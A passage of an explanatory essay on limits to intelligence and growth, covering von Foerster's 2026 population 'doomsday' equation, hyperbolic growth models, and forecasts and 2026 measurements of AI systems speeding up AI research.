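A limit on operations is a limit on speed, which Hutter argues is different from intelligence. Suppose a society of intelligent programs lives in a simulated world, and engineers make the whole simulation run a thousand times faster. The inhabitants, whom Hutter calls insiders, notice no change, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can observe our world, they see it slow down.

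Outsiders, who remain ordinary human beings, see events in the simulation pass too quickly to follow. For a while they can record the events and watch them in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment cannot keep up. The signals may also come to look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no pattern left in it. Outsiders might then detect heat and activity but be unable to tell that intelligence was responsible.

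If the engineers use the extra computing power to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society may make discoveries faster. An individual given more computing power while its surroundings stay the same can become more intelligent, because it has longer to think about each observation. But there is probably a limit to how much anyone can conclude from a fixed amount of information. Hutter draws the odd conclusion that computing power could grow enormously without either group ever witnessing an intelligence explosion.

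He then asks whether intelligence itself has a maximum. Skill at tic-tac-toe does, since nobody can play better than a strategy that never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, working through every possible continuation to the end of the game, but the calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out. A chess program can therefore keep improving, by smaller and smaller amounts, without reaching perfect play.

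Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg extended this idea to intelligence in general, which they defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent a score between 0 and 1 for its average performance across these environments, counting simple ones more heavily. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest score, but it would need infinite computing power. Real machines could approach its score but never equal it.

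Whether such progress counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale. A program whose score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 seems to be levelling off. If we measure it by 1/(1 − score) instead, the figures are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they grow without limit as the score approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but adds that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race.

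We learn little from the fact that this scale has a ceiling, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, whatever minds are like. It is more useful to ask how far below the ceiling people are. If they are close to it, a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than we are but not incomprehensibly so, and outsiders who watched a slow enough recording could understand what it was doing. That would count against the strong form of the limit thesis. Hutter doubts that we are so near the top, since people surpass dogs and dogs surpass worms, and there is no obvious reason for the series to stop with us, but he admits that he cannot rule it out.

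### Can ideas run out?

A good idea can replace an enormous number of operations. Lloyd's ideal one-kilogram computer would take about 58 years to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^60 one at a time. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. A limit on operations therefore does not by itself determine how much a mind could work out, which also depends on the ideas it has.

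Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that can be explained. He also thinks that explanations will keep growing without end, because each solved problem reveals new ones. Mathematics gives this some support. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of rules a computer could list can settle every question about whole numbers. However much a civilisation had proved, there would be more truths to find.

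The supply of ideas may be endless, but a civilisation has room for only some of them and could reach a point where it can learn nothing more. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of information over the history of the universe, and that finite information allows only a finite number of different computations. A memory of 10^31 bits can be in 2^(10^31) different states, far more than any being could use, but once it has been through them all it can only repeat itself. Thinking would then stop for lack of energy or memory, with most questions unanswered.

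A follower of Deutsch can reply that these limits come from present physics, which is a set of explanations that people may improve. Cosmologists changed their minds about the fate of the universe in 1998 and may be doing so again. This is a fair reason not to treat 10^120 as final, but corrections won't necessarily raise the limit, and the calculation about gravity made Lloyd's limit tighter.

### Stent's golden age

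Progress might also end long before it reaches any of these limits, and without greater minds appearing. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent predicted this in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). According to the Kirkus review of the book, he thought that the belief in progress had gone together with a desire for power over nature and a work ethic taught to children. In his view, success was now destroying all three, because people who have always had plenty do not grow up wanting to conquer anything.

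The chemist Richard Dickerson, reviewing the book at the time, called it two independent books in one cover. The first is a history of molecular genetics. The gene begins as an abstract concept, physicists then hope it will lead them to new laws of nature, and it finally turns out to be a molecule that ordinary chemistry can explain. Stent took this as a model of how a science runs out of great questions. The example proved a poor one, because in the following decades biologists learned to read, copy and edit genes, and found a great deal that they had not suspected in the 1960s.

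Vinge returned several times to Stent's golden age as the alternative to a singularity. In his 1993 talk, he noted that Stent himself had said superhuman intelligence would upset the forecast. In 1998 he gave a different reason for a golden age. Without superintelligence, our tools and design problems would become so complicated that overall progress would level off. His 2007 talk includes a hopeful future of this kind, in which people with hope, information and communication quickly start to behave more wisely than their leaders. He most wanted "a golden age that also involved progress".

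People would end up in similar circumstances under either explanation, but Stent's forecast fails if enough people stay curious or ambitious. Vinge's fails if machines take over the work that has become too complicated for people, which they have begun to do. In both cases, plenty would be left to discover but nobody would be able or willing to discover it, so neither forecast describes a maximum of thought.

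### Is this religion in technical terms?

Religions have also described a final state in which the dead live again and all minds are one. The scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, concludes that the singularity is more a cultural idea than a technological one. Like Christian accounts of the end of the world, it includes history moving towards a moment of salvation, signs that the moment is near, and victory over death. Christians who expected the end also expected events to accelerate as it approached. Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) makes a similar case about popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers feel trapped in the present world and look forward to a new one with perfected bodies.

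Krüger also notes two differences. Christian salvation usually depends on God's judgment of how a person has lived, whereas the singularity makes immortality available to everybody. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, while Vinge and Kurzweil offer no such description of what follows the singularity. Here they are closer to the mystics. Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly, and the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury wrote much the same about the light in which God dwells.

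Faruque, who writes from within Islamic philosophy, calls Kurzweil's outlook a form of techno-millenarianism. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, God is something that emerges when the universe becomes aware of itself, rather than its creator. The Islamic philosophers Faruque follows hold that consciousness is a kind of presence to oneself, which comes before any thought or mental representation. Faruque argues that a computer only processes representations, so no amount of computing would produce consciousness. If that is right, even a universe full of computronium would not become aware of itself.

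Many philosophers of mind would reject the premise, and Faruque does not try to refute them at length. The argument does not affect Lloyd's limit or Hutter's score, which apply to a machine whether or not it is conscious. It does threaten the ceilings that Teilhard and Kurzweil describe, because both predict growth in awareness as well as ability.

The usual reply to the religious critique is that an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but it turned out to be largely right. Krüger accepts that these are separate questions and says he is not assessing whether the singularity is technically feasible.

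An idea's ancestry matters more when it helps to explain why people believe the idea with little evidence. Krüger reports that in 1993 the MIT researcher Pattie Maes found that almost all the futurists she studied expected immortality to arrive in their own lifetimes, at about the time they turned 70. That is a good reason to distrust their dates. Steinhart finds a similar weakness in Tipler, who argued that intelligence will never die out partly because the principle is beautiful and beautiful principles in physics tend to be true. Lloyd's calculation, by contrast, uses the energy of a kilogram of matter and a result from quantum mechanics, and anyone who repeats it gets the same number, whatever they hope for.

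## Why do some growth equations reach infinity on a definite date?

Some equations that describe past growth quite well reach infinity on a particular date, even though physics seems to allow only a finite amount of computing. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Whether an equation has one depends on how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets bigger.

### Growth that speeds itself up

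Exponential growth eventually produces enormous numbers, but it never reaches infinity. If a town of 100 people grows by 1% a year, it has about 270 people after a century and 2.1 million after a thousand years. Its population always takes about 70 years to double.

Now suppose the growth rate rises with the size of the town, so that 100 people grow at 1% a year, 200 at 2% and 400 at 4%. This is hyperbolic growth. If N is the number of people, N increases at the rate aN², where a is 0.0001 in this example. This means that 1/N falls by 0.0001 every year. It starts at 0.01, so it reaches zero after exactly 100 years, and 1/N can be zero only if N is infinite. The town has 200 people after 50 years, 400 after 75 and 10,000 after 99, and the equation gives no number for year 100.

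An equation can reach infinity on a definite date even if the growth rate rises more slowly than the size, N. If the growth rate is proportional to N^B, this happens for any B above zero. The wait is 1 divided by the product of B and the starting growth rate. For the town, B is 1 and the starting rate is 1% a year, so the wait is 100 years. If B were 0.1, the wait would be 1,000 years.

If a quantity takes two years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Yudkowsky used this series in 1996 to describe machines that speed up their own development, and Land's list of dates has the same form.

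Growth can accelerate forever, with each doubling faster than the last, and still be finite on every date. If the doublings took 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, it would take 31 of them to fill four years and more than 12,000 to fill ten, and their total length would have no upper limit.

No real process could follow the four-year series to its end. The twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, and the sixtieth about a tenth of a billionth of a second, the time light takes to travel about three centimetres.

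### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind comes from *Doomsday*, an article on world population in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). *Doomsday* begins with fruit flies in milk bottles, whose population growth slows as their numbers rise because more flies compete for food. People, however, can talk to one another and cooperate. In the extreme case, the whole population would act like a single player in a game against nature and would play better as it grew, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

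Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an equation based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit, with t as the year, was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the equation behaves almost exactly like the imaginary town's. Its typical error was about 7% over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the infinite date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

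The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and the article's title named Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was presumably a joke.

In this equation, the time the population needs to double is always about half the time left. With 66 years to go in 1960, the next doubling would take 33 years and the one after that about 16. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". By its formula, though, even one day before the end there would be about 62 trillion people, each with a little over two square metres of land. The equation becomes impossible before that, because from the middle of 2025 it requires the population to double in less than nine months, and there would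 not be enough women to bear the babies.

As *Time* (1960) reported, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes him as a trained magician who never admitted how much of the article was a performance. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to publish about the article, he wrote a withering reply before learning that the letter was a joke. The article did seriously propose holding the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

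The figures below compare the formula with the United Nations estimates that Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces, for 1 January of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | UN growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
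| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

The equation's failure showed in the growth rate almost twenty years before it showed in the total population. The real growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, when the formula gave 1.5%, and by 1975 it had fallen below the formula's rate, which was still rising. As the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The real population was larger than the formula predicted for more than thirty years, and the two were equal only at the start of 1994, because a population that is ahead of the curve can grow too slowly for a long time before the curve catches up.

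The equation failed mainly because people chose to have fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid jobs, and people moved to cities. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), which is roughly the cut von Foerster and his colleagues asked for. *End of the world in 2026?*, a short derivation of the model, suggests that the equation went wrong by ignoring finite resources, but food shortages did not cause the slowdown.

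The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, and its central projection is a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer estimate by two economists that puts the peak in 2056.

The date passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) wrongly said that von Foerster had expected exponential growth to continue. An exponential forecast would have been close, since steady growth at the 1960 rate of 1.6% would have brought the population to about 8.5 billion at the start of 2026. That was luck, because the growth rate first rose and then fell by more than half, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of equation.

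### Curves through history

Other writers have found the same kind of curve in the whole history of the universe. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots 27 milestones listed by the forecaster Theodore Modis, from the first stars to the internet, and shows that the gaps between them get shorter. Kurzweil called this trend exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. The number of milestones per year is very close to 2 divided by the number of years left before 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives nearly the same equation, with a singular date of 2027.

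Under this equation, each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and 2029. Modis put the Industrial Revolution at about 1775, which is 254 years before 2029. Half of that is 127 years, so the next milestone should fall in 1902. His next entry, for modern physics, the car and the aeroplane, is at 1900. The rule fits the past well, but after the internet, which Modis put at 1995, it requires new milestones around 2012, 2020, 2025 and 2027, and infinitely many more before 2029. Even someone who thinks that AI is as important as the Industrial Revolution would have to find several other events of the same size for the rule to hold.

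The good fit is weak evidence that history itself has a hyperbolic shape. Korotayev was impressed that two people who used different sources, mostly in different languages, arrived at such similar equations. But both made their lists at about the same time, and both probably remembered recent events in more detail than old ones. Modis's list has one entry for everything between 1 billion and 430 million years ago, and one for everything between 1950 and 1995. A historian writing in 1900 might have given the railway and the telegraph their own entries, and so found a singular date early in the twentieth century.

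Korotayev reads 2027 and 2029 as dates for a turning point, after which change will gradually slow down, rather than for an explosion. World population gives this reading some support, but its turning point, when the number of people added each year peaked, came in 1990, almost 37 years before the formula reaches infinity.

### A model with chance in it

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits such an equation to estimates of gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE and earlier. The model includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, so it gives a range of possible dates for reaching infinity.

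Roodman found that the growth rate rises roughly as the 0.55 power of the size of the economy. If the economy doubles, its growth rate goes up by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. Because each doubling time shrinks by this proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, a little over three times the length of the first. Starting from 2019, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite.

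That certainty exists only inside the model, and the dates change considerably with the data. When Roodman uses figures only up to 2000, the median date is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moves it to 2047. With another economist's estimates of past output, also up to 2000, the median is 2022, which has already passed. When he applies the same method to population, including the figures since 1960, the median is 2175 instead of von Foerster's 2026. When he applies it to output per person, the typical run of the model reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

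Roodman himself also points out that world output has fallen further and further below the model's predictions since 1960. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, with no clear acceleration. Roodman argues that this steady growth is harder to explain than explosive growth. Once somebody has an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger economy with more people should produce ideas faster and grow faster. Standard economic models produce steady growth mostly because economists build it into the assumptions.

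Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks the same theory can explain both the long acceleration of growth and its recent steadiness. For most of history, more output meant that more children survived, and more people meant more ideas. When richer families began to have fewer children, extra output stopped producing extra people and the loop broke. If this is right, the failure of von Foerster's equation and the slowdown in Roodman's have the same cause. Growth could accelerate again if something else turned output into new ideas, which is why forecasters are interested in machines that do research.

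Roodman's model also makes forecasts that don't involve infinite output. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, a rate at which it would double every 2.6 years. This forecast is much more useful than one of infinite output in 2047, which is impossible.

### What an infinite value means

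Water circling a drain moves faster as it nears the centre. A simple equation gives its speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which makes the speed infinite at the centre itself. No water in a real bath moves infinitely fast, because the middle of the whirlpool is a hole full of air. The equation fails there because it leaves out something that doesn't matter further away.

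Growth equations fail in the same way. Roodman lists three things his model leaves out. Real economies cannot invest and invent continuously, which may not matter when growth is 1% a year but would at 1% an hour. People would change how much they save and spend if the world were changing so fast. And the Earth receives only a limited flow of usable energy.

The date on which an equation reaches infinity is therefore the latest date at which it could stop being true. It does not show when the equation will fail, which for world population was decades earlier, or what will happen instead. In a version of Roodman's model where production uses up natural resources, output rises steeply towards the same kind of explosion, then falls to zero when the resources collapse. World population growth instead slowed gradually.

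The infinite value is also not evidence about whether people could understand what comes next. Von Foerster did not foresee that families would become smaller, but demographers can explain it quite well without a greater mind. Conversely, minds that nobody could understand might arrive while every curve on the chart stayed finite.

### A trilemma

Facts like these are the basis of a general argument against talk of a technological singularity:

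1. The word "singularity" has a literal meaning here, or a metaphorical one, or none.
2. If it is literal, it refers to an infinite value. Such values are products of the mathematics and probably never occur in nature.
3. If it is metaphorical, it refers to a huge transformation that people expect because technology has been growing exponentially. But the same data fit a curve that levels off, so they do not support the prediction.
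4. If it means nothing, then claims about it mean nothing either.
5. So we should stop using the idea.

Step 2 is right, but few people dispute it. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite, and Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop an explosion before it became infinite. Chalmers adds that machines might go far beyond human ability before they met those limits. The water in the bath does speed up near the drain, and ruling out an infinite speed does not tell us how fast it goes. A defender of the trilemma can still insist that Chalmers's claim must be either literal or metaphorical, but that does not settle how far growth could go. Lloyd's limit on computing leaves room for more than a hundred doublings.

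It is hard to tell from early figures whether growth will level off. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the unlimited one is 32 and the other is 31. After ten years they are 1,024 and 506. Early data also do a poor job of fixing the date when a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. Moving that date to about 2100 in von Foerster's population equation, with a slightly different exponent, still gives a fairly good fit to the data.

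This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a date off a trend, including Kurzweil. But it does not show that growth will level off soon. If machines levelled off at a thousand times human ability, they would still change the world, and people would hardly notice the levelling. Some defenders of the trilemma say that progress in AI is already slowing because intelligence depends on many processes that researchers have not begun to study, but the machine proofs of 2026 make a slowdown hard to believe.

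Step 3 also assumes that a metaphorical singularity has to rest on a trend. Good's argument rests on a feedback loop and would be just as strong without any trend data. Vinge's claim about understanding depends on what greater minds would be like, not on the hardware trends he used to predict dates. Either argument may be wrong, but a growth curve that levels off does not refute it.

Both claims are also meaningful, so step 4 does not apply to them. Vinge gave his prediction a time limit, so events can contradict it. Writers can therefore avoid the trilemma if they say what they mean by the singularity and give a reason to expect it beyond extrapolating a curve.

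The advice to give up the word "singularity" is still reasonable, because the word makes it easy to confuse a property of some equations with an event in history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* avoids the word without weakening its argument.

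## What do forecasts of an intelligence explosion claim, and on what evidence?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can extend a growth curve, but the more careful ones start from I. J. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, and address whether it would continue and how fast. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom gave general answers in 2010 and 2014, respectively. Forecasters have since reduced much of the question to one number, and in 2026 outside researchers began to measure the loop inside a company that builds AI.

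### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then takes four lines:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
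3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. That is much more cautious than most forecasts now in circulation.

For the first premise, he argued that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who know what they are aiming at should eventually manage it too. The second premise depends on whether their method can be extended. Parents produce human-level minds, but nobody knows how to extend their method, since having more children does not produce cleverer ones. If engineers reach human level by training a program, however, they can improve the training method or run it for longer.

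The third premise rests on Good's loop. Chalmers saw that the loop works only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the gains halve each time, so that the first machine is 10% better than its makers, the second is 5% better than the first, and the third is 2.5% better than the second. No machine in the series would then be more than about 21% better than the original makers, however many generations follow.

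Chalmers listed other ways the argument could fail. Intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level. Machines might become better at designing machines without gaining the other abilities that people care about. There might also be defeaters, meaning anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He had no decisive argument against any of these obstacles, but was inclined to take defeaters most seriously. Today's forecasters make a similar exception when they say that a date assumes no deliberate slowdown.

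### Bostrom's equation

Chalmers's argument could be sound even if each step took thirty years. Bostrom tried to say what determines the speed. In *Superintelligence* he proposed that

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when much effort produces little gain. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it, and he expected growth to speed up sharply there.

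*Against the singularity hypothesis* reports the figures from an example he gave. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months, for the same reason that von Foerster's population equation does. The same figures follow if a fixed team of people could double the system's intelligence every 18 months on their own, and if the system contributes as much effort as the whole team at the start and its contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence. Under these assumptions, intelligence becomes infinite exactly when the people alone would have finished their first doubling.

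Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or longer. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely, but the equation does not by itself make any of the three more likely. If recalcitrance, the term for whatever makes progress hard, rises faster than effort, growth slows. In 2014 nobody had measured recalcitrance.

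### One number

Much of the later work has tried to define an intelligence explosion in measurable terms. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts with AI software, which covers training algorithms, artificial training data and every other improvement that does not need more chips. One can measure software quality by how little computing the software needs. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing, quality has doubled.

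The number, usually written r, is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done on the software doubles. Suppose people have put a million hours into improving a piece of software. If a second million hours doubles its quality, r is 1. If the quality more than doubles, r is above 1.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. With r at 1.2, the loop works like this:

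1. To double the quality of the software, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), which is about 1.78.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, research goes twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or about 0.89, times as long as the one before.

If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The next table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

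| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 6 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | about 8 months |

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 range for r runs from the first value in the table to the last, with a central estimate of 1.2. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. The best evidence therefore puts r close to the point that separates speeding up from slowing down, but it is consistent with almost any outcome. Davidson and colleagues accordingly gave about even odds that progress would accelerate if AI did all the software research.

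### Three explosions

AI could improve software and design better chips, and robots could build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues expect these feedback loops to start in that order. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate it. Chip design is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and building factories requires advanced robots. This gives three kinds of explosion, the first driven by software alone, the second by software and chip design, and the third by all three loops.

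| Explosion | What AI has to improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^13 times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip designs | Many months to produce the new chips | About 75% | A further 10^6 times |
| Full-stack | Software, chip designs and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 10^5 times, or 10^14 with the sun's energy captured in space |

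The improvement is in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase, so the software loop could produce about four such jumps before running out. The percentages don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

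The last percentage is high because the argument for it is mostly simple arithmetic. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so doubling the inputs at least doubles the outputs, unless raw materials run short. If the robots also improve their own designs even slightly, growth accelerates. An explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop were weak, but it would be later, more gradual, and spread across the countries that make chips.

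For Davidson and colleagues, an intelligence explosion does not require progress to keep accelerating. If AI replaced human researchers and made progress ten times faster, they would call the result an explosion even if every later step took as long as the one before.

Checking a forecast of takeoff speed requires an observable start and end. Bostrom's categories depend on the time between two levels of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the world economy, which now takes more than twenty years to double. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economic output is easy to measure, but the answer would come late, since software could improve enormously before the effect appeared in output.

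Davidson and colleagues compare how much AI progress would speed up with 1% more human researchers and with 1% more AIs. By their definition, the transition begins when the second effect is a tenth of the first and ends when it reaches nine tenths. It could last anywhere from months to decades, and the pace of progress could rise by a factor of 2 or of 100 over that time. They admit that the thresholds are arbitrary, but people who disagree about takeoff can use them to say exactly what they disagree about.

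### Measuring the loop in 2026

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic used its own models to rate the work in its internal records, including Slack messages, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it finds the problem itself and works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

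The index measures the amount of work, which is a poor guide to progress if a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Claude might lead a quarter of all tasks while people still make every choice about what to try next. The change took only six months, and that speed is more informative than the level.

The nonprofit evaluation group METR tried to measure how much the use of AI speeds up AI progress. Its researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, with access to the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not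 the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speedup would be a return to normal.

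Outsiders cannot judge how much weight these doubts deserve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much."

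Other figures are more dramatic and less reliable. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR reasonably treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed that the tools had made them faster. Models have improved enormously since then, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether they have sped up. The amount of code is a firmer measure of activity. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

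### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in that year. Five days after METR's report, the group revised its forecasts for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually every task.

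All of them now think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance that the second arrives before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestones soonest, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Several kinds of evidence influenced the group, most of all METR's report. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. In the group's previous model, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026. The speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

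Lifland and colleagues then extended the recent trends in several ways. They emphasized what they call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending the staff's estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027.

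The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all of them start from data about Anthropic, and several start from the same report. Large revisions to the forecasts are another reason for caution. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's update of last December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for that milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The forecasts changed little in August, but in November one author's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but if a few months of evidence can move a date by three years, later evidence could move it back.

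The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected an acceleration, still gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a probability of a little under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and rejects the kind of evidence the forecasts use. He looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier.

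Naam had little data from Anthropic, so he does not contradict METR directly. AI research may also be less messy than most work, because a new training method either lowers the cost of a result or it doesn't. But nobody has published a direct measurement of how good AI is at deciding which method to try.

### Do good ideas run out?

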